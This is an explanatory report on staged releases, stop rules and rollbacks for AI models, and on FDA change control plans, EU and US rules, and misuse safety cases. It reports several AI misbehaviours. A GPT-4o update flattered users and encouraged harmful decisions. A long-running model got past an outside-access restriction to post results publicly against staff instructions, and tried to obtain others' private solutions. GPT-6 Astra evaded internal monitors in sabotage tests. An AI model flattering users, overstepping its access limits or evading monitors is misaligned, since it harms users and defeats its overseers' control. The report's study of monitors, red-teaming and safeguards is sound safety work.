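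*L* can also support a wider release. If the rate has risen to 1.2 in 1,000, *L* has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/20, so a fall to 1/20 is good evidence against a rise of that size. The company should still set a minimum length for the canary, because people use a chatbot differently at weekends.

Teams usually watch many measures at once. With 50 independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless update has a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Raising the limit for each measure from $20 to $1,000 brings the overall chance back to 5% or less. Real problems then take only about 2.3 times as long to detect, because *L* grows exponentially when there is a problem.

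The calculation treats the old failure rate as known and the conversations as independent. But the old rate changes from day to day, so the team should compare the canary's failure rate with the old version's over the same period. One determined user can also produce dozens of bad conversations, so it may be better to count affected users.

### Stop rules

An alarm is useful only if someone has to act on it. For AI tools used in heart care, Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, recommend tying each monitored measure to an action chosen in advance and specifying who is responsible for it. They favour a few measures that staff can interpret over a single headline score. Their templates are illustrations that nobody has validated, but the advice applies well beyond hospitals. For the nerve-agent filter and the model behind it, a company might write these rules before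 the canary starts:

- If *L* reaches 1,000 on any measure of harm, the software returns all canary users to the old version.
- If a reviewer confirms even one usable answer about making a nerve agent, the safety lead on duty ends the canary without waiting for more data.
- If false positives double, the canary stays at its current size while engineers investigate.
- If an expert tester raises a concern that no measure covers, the release waits until a named manager has answered it in writing.

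Rules written in advance help because the drawbacks of stopping a release are obvious and immediate, while the harm it prevents is uncertain. The last rule covers cases where the numbers look good but people still have doubts, as happened at OpenAI in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

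The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some experts who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's research teams were studying related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. Given the good results, OpenAI released the update despite the experts' concerns, a decision it later called wrong.

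The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on user approval. A larger test of the same kind would only have made the company more confident in the wrong result. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

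OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Some people had the update for up to five days.

The prompt edit was a sensible stopgap because staff could make it within hours. But it created a new version that had to work immediately for a very large number of people, and prompt edits can have large side effects, as they did in the hospital robot tests.

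A slower rollout would probably have helped more than a larger A/B test. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If they had all been eligible for the update, releasing it to 1% of them for a week would have reached about 5 million people, enough for complaints like these to appear while the other 99% kept the old version.

OpenAI promised afterwards to let problems such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' hands-on checks, and in some cases invite volunteers to try a version before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected subtle effects, but it promised to explain even subtle updates and their known limitations in future. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra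 17 months later is consistent with the promise to let behaviour block a release.

### A long-running model withdrawn from internal use

In 2026, OpenAI found a different kind of problem much earlier in the release process. Its model, built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited internal use.

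In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for submitting them to a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a restriction on outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up on submitting when they met the restriction. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

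OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but over a task lasting hours or days, a series of acceptable-looking actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. After several incidents, OpenAI paused access and made four main changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
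- It added a monitor that follows a whole task, and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed actions to be low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

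The withdrawal is good evidence for starting with a small, closely watched group, because OpenAI found the problem and paused the model before giving it to customers. The evidence for bringing the model back is weaker. OpenAI doesn't report how many replays it ran or what share of bad actions the safeguards caught. It acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its actions in a replay, so some replays may not have tested the safeguards. Replaying known failures also can't show how the monitor handles new ones, just as replaying old jailbreaks can miss a regression.

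The monitor also interrupted legitimate work. OpenAI had deliberately made it strict at first and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less often. Each adjustment could let a bad action through again, so OpenAI would need to rerun the replays as well as count the interruptions.

### Tiered access to GPT-6 Astra

A canary release gives a random group early access for a limited time, while tiered access gives different groups different capabilities and can last as long as the product does. OpenAI chose tiered access for GPT-6 Astra because the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. This ability can help criminals break into software as well as help companies repair it.

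| Group | Access to Astra |
|---|---|
| Selected organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme | The model itself from 3 September 2026 |
| Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers | The model in the days that followed, for defensive tasks such as code review but not for writing exploits |
| A small group of alpha testers | Advanced cybersecurity work at first |
| Daybreak Blue, a tier for defenders | Advanced defensive work after the alpha testers |
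| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | A version that refuses a wider range of security requests |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the order of release, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the limits for ordinary users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the other tiers and reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI says business customers can set further limits, such as restricting Astra to approved websites and desktop applications.

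OpenAI also built a stop rule into individual tasks. Whenever an outside customer uses the model with tools, classifiers check its reasoning and actions. If they detect something that looks unauthorised, a ChatGPT or Codex user may have to review the action before the task continues. For developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

A monitor is only useful if it can detect the problem. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, and its written reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these tests included instructions to avoid detection, so they don't show that the model would do so unprompted. But the results do make a lack of alerts weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

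Tiers give defenders time to find and repair flaws before the public gets the same capabilities, but they can also keep useful tools from people who need them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports security researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intends, and plans to adjust them.

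Each tier also counts as a separate version for testing, because an attack that fails against the strict public version may succeed against one with looser limits.

### Releases since October 2026

OpenAI has since used the same approach for a more specialised model. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red. This tier is for authorised work such as testing a client's defences by attacking them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, all approved Daybreak Red customers would get the model over the following weeks. OpenAI also opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole tier on 5 November.

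OpenAI also tightened the conditions for using GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA lists stricter requirements for identity and account security, more monitoring, and more frequent checks with OpenAI during risky requests. Account security matters because an attacker who steals an approved customer's login can bypass vetting.

Anthropic also sells the same underlying model with different safeguards. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than Fable. Anthropic offers it to organisations that have passed its verification programmes, and to business customers through a security product.

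A staged release needs a stop rule for training too, because an agent that uses tools during training can affect outsiders before any employee has started using it. In October, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models after the September pause, but without internet access. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had used AI agents to look for weaknesses in the outside services its training systems still relied on, such as those for logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI plans to keep models in training offline until it considers its safeguards adequate.

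### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback changes what the product does next but can't reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's staff quickly withdrew the long-running model's public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The submission revealed only a faster way to train a small language model, but a password or a working attack would have been just as hard to take back. Similarly, restoring the old version of GPT-4o would not have helped anyone who had already quit a job or broken up with a partner on the withdrawn version's advice. To find and warn such people, a company needs records of who had which version and when.

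A company can't recall released weights. It can publish a repaired version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it, and attackers have a good reason to. The company can reduce this risk by first offering the model through its own service, where it could run a canary release and fix the problems it finds before publishing the weights.

Rolling back can also bring back problems that the update fixed, such as a jailbreak that attackers may have kept. A probe trained on the new weights may give wrong results on the old ones, so engineers need to restore the weights, probe, thresholds and system prompt together, and test the combination before they need to roll back.

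Some users will already depend on the new version. A hospital might be using it to summarise records too long for the old one, and a sudden rollback would interrupt that work. Others may prefer it, as the people in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to prefer the sycophantic GPT-4o. A company can run both versions for a while to give customers time to switch back, but anyone still using the new one remains exposed to the fault. That may be acceptable if the fault is an irritating style, but not if the model gives out weapons instructions.

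Companies can make rollbacks faster by practising them. In the example with 100 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations occurs ten times a day after a full release. During a 24-hour rollback, like the one for GPT-4o, about five more people will be harmed if users return to the old version at a steady rate, and up to ten if most return near the end. During a one-hour rollback, the expected number is below one.

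## Rules for approving changes in advance

Engineers can withdraw a faulty version within hours, but in a regulated industry the repaired version may need a regulator's permission before anyone can use it. A regulator has three basic options: review every change before release, approve a range of changes in advance, or leave changes to the maker and step in if something goes wrong.

When a regulator reviews every change, someone with no stake in the release examines the evidence each time, but the process is slow. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that approval takes more than a year for some AI-enabled medical devices. The workload is also heavy. By the end of 2024, the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through its strictest route, and their makers had filed 53,315 applications to change them, or about 32 per device.

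If the regulator lets the company approve its own changes, updates reach users quickly, but the company doesn't have to convince anyone else that they are safe. Most updates to general-purpose AI models are released this way.

The FDA uses all three approaches for medical devices. A maker normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without one if it documents them. For significant changes that it can describe in advance, it can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device.

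The FDA first described predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets a maker change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version differed little from the draft, except that it covered all AI instead of only machine learning. In August 2024, the FDA also proposed guidance for other kinds of device in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*. The current edition of the AI guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

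Few AI devices had a plan at first. Of the 1,016 that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, only 15 had one, according to Carvalho and colleagues.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three-part structure of the previous edition (2024), which is the source of the details below.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain its software on more data of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The maker must also specify how often it expects to update the device, whether updates are automatic, and whether every hospital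 gets the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four things:

- how the maker collects data and uses it for training and testing;
- how it retrains the model;
- how it tests the new version, and which results are good enough for release;
- how it installs the update, informs users and monitors the device afterwards.

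The FDA wants each change on the list to have its own test in the protocol.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks. According to Carvalho and colleagues, it should also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update.

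Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker produces the same evidence for each change that it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own records. If the maker judges that the results meet the plan's criteria, it can release the update. When it later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarises the updates it has made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

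### Changes outside the plan

By law, a device changed under a plan has to stay within its intended use, so software authorised to detect one lung disease can't become a general chest-scan reader. The FDA also expects most plans to leave the device's "indications for use" unchanged, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. It makes some exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the software can work with.

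The maker can't change the plan on its own either. It generally has to submit a new application to loosen the criteria or add a change. The same usually applies if a listed update fails its test or the maker departs from the protocol. A maker that releases such an update anyway is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

Plans can include automatic updates, in which software retrains and installs the model without a person approving each step. The FDA is more cautious about these updates, and suggests that makers set clear limits on how much they can change the model and discuss their plans with the agency before submitting an application.

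Another rule limits bio-creep between products. Many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device's maker has to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version that the existing device's maker approved under the plan. A later version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

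The FDA also recommends informing users through the device's label, which should mention the plan and, where appropriate, describe the changes made so far, the data behind them and the device's current performance. The August 2025 edition also covers labelling, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

### An update to Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can look similar, and telling them apart sometimes requires a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report how the second version performed in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive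 Diagnosis*. Their affiliations include IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

The first version used only the scan. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a deep breath), then combines the two models' results. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses the first version. This change is similar to the FDA's example of adding age as an input.

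The plan required the new version to meet the same fixed standards as the original, with a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The new version also had to pass a non-inferiority test against the first, with a margin of ten percentage points for each measure. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. None of the 300 had been in the training data, and surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis in 94.7% of cases.

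| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | Above 30% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | Above 80% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% | |

Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher), and its specificity was 1.4 points higher (from 0.5 points lower to 3.7 points higher). Both intervals are inside the ten-point margin.

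The evidence that version 2 is better is much weaker. Version 2 found 37 of the 83 IPF cases, compared with 34 for version 1, and raised 26 false alarms, compared with 29. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, so version 2 must have been right about eight of them and version 1 about two. The paper reports a *p*-value of 1.00 for the comparison, but that appears to test whether the versions diagnosed IPF equally often, which they did, 63 times each. Testing which version was right more often gives a *p*-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be chance. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well.

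The sensitivity margin was generous. A new version that found 31% of cases instead of 41% would have missed a quarter of those the old one caught, and would only just have reached the limit. For specificity, the fixed standard of 80% is stricter than the ten-point margin, because it allows a fall of only 6.6 points from 86.6%. The fixed standards also limit bio-creep.

Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise. However, the study that supported the original authorisation used these patients too, and their data will become less informative each time the company reuses it. The patients came from two US centres, and their scans came from collections dating from 2005 to 2018. The test is good evidence that the update did no serious damage to performance on familiar data, but it provides little evidence about performance on patients or scanners new to both versions.

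Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that this is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, and for a modest change they are probably right. But the process is much slower than updates to general-purpose AI. The validation came out in July 2026, around two years after the FDA authorised the first version.

### Turning a plan into decisions

The FDA largely lets each manufacturer set its own numerical criteria. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that neither US nor EU rules specify which measures should trigger an update or a rollback, how large a drop is acceptable, or how to detect that the patient population has changed. They built software that applies such rules automatically. It approves each new version, approves it conditionally, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It also raises a separate alarm if the version already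 in use is at risk.

A separate alarm is useful because a new version can fail its test just as the old one stops working. A company that only considered whether to release the new version would reject it and leave patients with the faulty old one.

The researchers tried the system on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and they allowed later versions to fall 1.5 points below that before clinicians had to review them. In the seventh round of retraining, they mixed in data from another hospital, and sensitivity fell to 70.2%. That was above the fixed minimum of 66%, but the system sent the version to clinicians because its sensitivity was more than 1.5 points below the first version's. In the tenth round, they deliberately corrupted the data. Sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and the system rejected the new version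 and raised the alarm about the old one.

In the eighth round, the system approved a version with a sensitivity of 69.7%, which was lower than in the seventh round and 2.6 points below the first version. This approval is harder to explain, because the 1.5-point tolerance would seem to rule it out. A company that automates its change rules therefore needs to test them as carefully as it tests the model.

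Most of these rounds used invented problems, and Afdideh and colleagues present their thresholds only as illustrations. They also tested whether the system could tell real patients at one hospital from those at another. It raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital and detected every batch from the other one once batches had at least 500 patients. A small clinic might take a long time to see that many. The system also can't detect a change in how symptoms relate to the disease if the patients' measurements look the same as before.

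Such monitoring matters because existing safety reports can miss a gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database. A slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it there.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act also exempts some planned changes from a new review. Under Article 43(4), any "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For high-risk systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) does not count changes as substantial if the provider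 determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

For example, if the provider of a hospital triage tool described monthly retraining in the first assessment, including the limits on how performance may change, an update within those limits needs no new assessment. Selling the tool for diagnosis does require a new assessment, because the purpose has changed. The Act's wording leaves a lot of room for argument about changes between those cases. Carvalho and colleagues complain that it doesn't make clear which changes are substantial, and they note that Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on this.

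Experts disagree about whether the EU already has change plans. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write that the AI Act allows them, while Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU law sets up an equivalent of the FDA's pathway. Both have a point, because the Act exempts planned changes but has nothing like the FDA's detailed account of what a plan should contain. Medical devices also come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, where an update may count as a "significant change" that needs its own new assessment.

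The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It also lets the Commission drop some AI Act duties for devices where the device rules already provide equivalent protection, and gives it until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

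In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform that would add change plans to the device rules themselves. Freyer and colleagues expect the European Parliament and Council to adopt it in 2027 or 2028, if at all. Until then, device makers have to plan updates without knowing which rules will apply.

### Updates to general-purpose models

A chatbot that can write poems, repair software and discuss symptoms has no single intended purpose that an update could change, so the EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been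 able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

A company that signs this chapter writes a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The report lists foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The company has to update the report if something materially undermines the argument. More training, new tools or a large increase in the computing power used for each answer could undermine it. When the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment and report before it offers the changed model in the EU. It also has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

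An FDA plan lists the changes a device maker may make, and any other significant change needs a review. A company that follows the Code instead lists what would invalidate its safety argument, and can make other changes without updating the report. The Code's approach suits a model with open-ended uses better, because nobody has to predict every update. But the company is the first to judge whether an update undermines its argument, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the update before release.

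California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model, or "substantially modified" version of an old one, before or when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.

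The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report. Two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether to report it. The required risk summaries also cover only catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users, as one GPT-4o update did, might need no new risk summary even if it affected hundreds of millions of people.

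New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days. Companies do not need either state's approval before releasing an update.

### The case for advance approval, and its limits

Supporters of change plans can point to Europe, where the cost of new assessments often leads companies to sell devices with a model that never changes, according to Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips. Such a model can lose accuracy as patients, equipment and medical practice change. When companies respond this way, a rule that every update needs a review leads to very few updates, and patients get an ageing product.

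A plan also commits the company to a standard before it knows the results. Without one, a company that has spent months on an update will be tempted to find reasons why a disappointing score is good enough. Under a plan, it would have to ask the regulator to change the criteria and explain why. A plan also lets the regulator concentrate on whether the method is sound instead of reading dozens of similar applications.

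For AI safeguards, speed is an even better argument for approving changes in advance. If attackers find a way around a weapons filter, they can keep using it while a regulator reviews the repair. If the regulator had already approved a procedure for retraining the filter, the company could release the repair as soon as it passed its tests.

Freyer and colleagues support change plans but object that the plans cover only changes the maker can foresee, which makers of innovative AI often can't do. Their example is a system that looks up medical papers in a database. Its answers can change whenever someone adds a paper, even if the maker does nothing. Plans also don't suit a model that keeps learning without a fixed limit. Even for foreseeable changes, makers' experience in the United States suggests that a plan's flexibility depends on how much the regulator will accept.

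This objection is right about what plans can cover, but it isn't a reason to avoid them for changes that makers can predict. A maker can still apply for a normal review of unexpected changes. It can also predict a type of change without knowing the details. For example, a company can be confident that there will be a new jailbreak next month and that it will want to retrain its filter in response, even though it doesn't know what the jailbreak will look like.

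A more serious worry is that the maker judges its own results. Readers can check Fibresolve's numbers because the researchers published them and the criteria were simple. A company with looser criteria, or one that chose which failed tests to repeat, could release a worse version without the regulator noticing until much later. Regulators could reduce that risk by inspecting a random sample of updates or by having an independent party hold the test data. Either would cost far less than reviewing every update.

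### A change plan for a chatbot

The FDA's format would work quite well for a single safeguard. For the nerve-agent filter, the plan might look like this:

| Planned change | Test before release | What would need a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the filter on new jailbreaks | Non-inferiority tests on old and fresh requests, for both missed attacks and false positives | Using the filter for a different kind of danger |
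| Move the blocking threshold within a stated range | Shadow deployment on live traffic, and a test for missed attacks | A threshold outside the range |
| Refit a probe after the model's weights change | The same tests on the whole system, and a set number of hours of new red-teaming | A new model that fails them, or one with new abilities such as reading images |

The filter has one task and a small number of measurable errors, and relevant experts can usually agree on whether an answer would help someone make a nerve agent. It resembles Fibresolve in these respects. The main difference is that attackers, unlike lung disease, adapt to the filter, so the plan has to test each update against new attacks and can't rely on the same 300 cases.

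The format works much less well for the model behind the filter. A new generation may change almost everything the model does, so a description of modifications would be either very vague or thousands of items long. The FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes because it can't judge a vague plan.

Testing is also much harder. Fibresolve's plan had two main measures, but a company that listed 50 uses of its chatbot and chose two measures for each would have 100. At 9,700 requests per measure, as in the earlier half-point example, it would need nearly a million requests to test each version, and even an equally safe version would almost never pass all 100 tests. The company would have to loosen the criteria or choose a few that mattered most, and users would still find uses that weren't on the list.

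Many of those uses also have no equivalent of a biopsy to show which answer was right. Doctors could eventually establish which patients had IPF, but no test can establish the best reply to someone who describes a traumatic memory. A regulator would have to decide which behaviour it wanted before it could approve a method for measuring such replies.

A workable division would be to give advance approval to changes in narrow components, such as filters, monitors and thresholds, and require a full assessment for a new generation of the model. Smaller changes to the model, such as extra training or a new system prompt, fall in between. A company could make these under a plan approved in advance if the changes stayed within strict limits on a few severe harms and on the share of decisions that changed.

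Companies that build products on someone else's model also face changes they didn't make. Suppose a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model and gets a change plan approved for it. If the model's maker then retrains the model, the tool might behave differently. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that under Article 25 the supplier takes on the duties of a high-risk provider when it gives the model a medical purpose. The model's maker must give the supplier the information it needs, but the supplier may have no practical way to force a foreign company to do so.

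Khan and Saeed recommend that suppliers demand this documentation in the purchase contract. For a change plan to work, the contract would also need to guarantee access to a fixed version for a stated period, and notice before the model's maker withdraws it. The supplier could then test the next version while hospitals kept using the old one. If the maker offered a model only under a name that could point to a different version next week, the supplier couldn't promise a regulator how its tool would change.

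## Evidence that stays valid across versions

A supplier that can't control when its underlying model changes needs evidence that stays valid across versions. It can get this evidence by testing the idea behind a safeguard while the software changes. It can also write out the whole argument that a product is safe, and keep checking that argument for as long as people use the product.

### Trials of a principle

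Makers of health apps faced this problem before makers of chatbots did. *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) discusses software that helps people exercise, lose weight or cope with depression. Trials of such apps are often too slow to keep up with updates, and researchers who find a flaw halfway through have three poor options. They can keep testing a version they know is faulty, change it without telling anyone, or report the change and face the question of what they tested.

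Mohr and colleagues propose testing a principle instead, meaning a set of rules for how an app carries out certain strategies and how using it leads to an outcome. Before the trial, the researchers write a "principle statement" that names the strategies, the aim and any essential features. For the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal, the statement might have been that the app uses logging and charts to support goal setting, self-monitoring and feedback, so as to help people lose weight and exercise more.

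| Part of the app | Example | Can it change during the trial? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Weight loss | No, a new aim needs a new trial |
| Strategies | Goal setting, self-monitoring, feedback | Usually not |
| Features | Food log, charts, reminders | Yes, if the principle statement leaves them out |
| Form of a feature | Typing or scanning, text or video | Yes, on the same condition |
| Timing | Daily or weekly messages | Yes, on the same condition |

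MyFitnessPal could have added a barcode scanner mid-trial, because scanning only makes logging easier. Adding social networking would probably have spoiled the trial, because a good result might then have come from other motives, such as not wanting to let friends down.

Some changes cause harm that is harder to foresee. Automatic step counting saves effort, but people who no longer record their own exercise may notice less about their habits. A leaderboard can motivate some users and discourage others, which makes results more variable and a real effect harder to detect. Mohr and colleagues want researchers to record in advance how much use they expect, and to compare each change with the first version as well as the latest, since small changes can add up, as in bio-creep. The control group's results can also be hidden from the people choosing the changes, so that they can't steer the trial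 towards success.

For the analysis, Mohr and colleagues suggest a series of smaller trials, one for each version, against a common control condition. In simplified form, the effect on one person is

effect = *β* × *v* × *u*,

where *β* is the effect of the best possible version when someone uses it fully, *v* is how close the current version comes to that (from 0 to 1), and *u* is how fully the person uses it. If *β* is a weight loss of 6 kg, a version with *v* = 0.5 that someone half uses takes off 1.5 kg. The formula they offer for *u* needs correcting, because it gives a value of one half to someone who never opens the app. They present it as an illustration.

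A good result supports the claim that apps built on the principle help people, but it doesn't show that every version helped or that a later version will help if it drops part of the principle. Mohr and colleagues point out that buyers could use the principle statement to tell when the app they receive no longer matches the one they paid for.

The approach could work for the instruction that makes medical chatbots list missing evidence before they diagnose. The principle might be that patients make fewer harmful decisions when a chatbot shows them what information it lacks. During a year-long trial, the company could replace the model several times and reword the instruction, as long as both groups got each new model on the same day and only one group had the safeguard, but it couldn't also give that group a button for calling a doctor.

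The researchers would need to report each version separately. In this invented example, two trials have the same average result:

| Reduction in harmful decisions | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 28% | 31% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Second trial | 55% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 30% |

The first trial gives good reason to expect a reduction of about 30% with version 5. In the second, the safeguard has become nearly useless, perhaps because newer models admit uncertainty without it. Telling the two patterns apart takes far more participants than estimating the average reduction, because only a quarter of them are assigned to each version.

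Trials of principles don't work well for weapons filters because attackers can learn to defeat a principle that worked last month. Even where such a trial is possible, the company still has to argue that the version it sells today is safe.

### A safety case for a system that changes daily

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse, put filters on its inputs and outputs, and added identity checks, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks. It also retrains the assistant and the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. No version lasts more than a day, so the argument has to cover how the developer maintains the system.

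The main claim is that the assistant doesn't add more than a threshold *T* of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year. The claims that support it are, in plain words:

- The assistant can add that much harm only by helping novices along one known path.
- Tests of the safeguards err on the side of caution.
- The calculation that turns test results into risk also errs on the side of caution, even for a month in which the safeguards suddenly stop working.
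- The risk forecast for one month ahead is below *T*.
- The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

Experts support the first claim by judging the results of dangerous-capability tests. The argument depends heavily on that claim, because a second path to the same harm would need its own requests, tests and estimates.

For the safeguard tests, experts write a representative set of dangerous requests, and a red team tries to get them answered. Each member's result is a curve of requests answered against time spent. The red team has to be more skilled than the attackers in question, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer pays large sums for success and hires people with no other stake in the result, such as shares in the company. Banning red-teamers' accounts would delay the test, so the developer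 instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their time spent.

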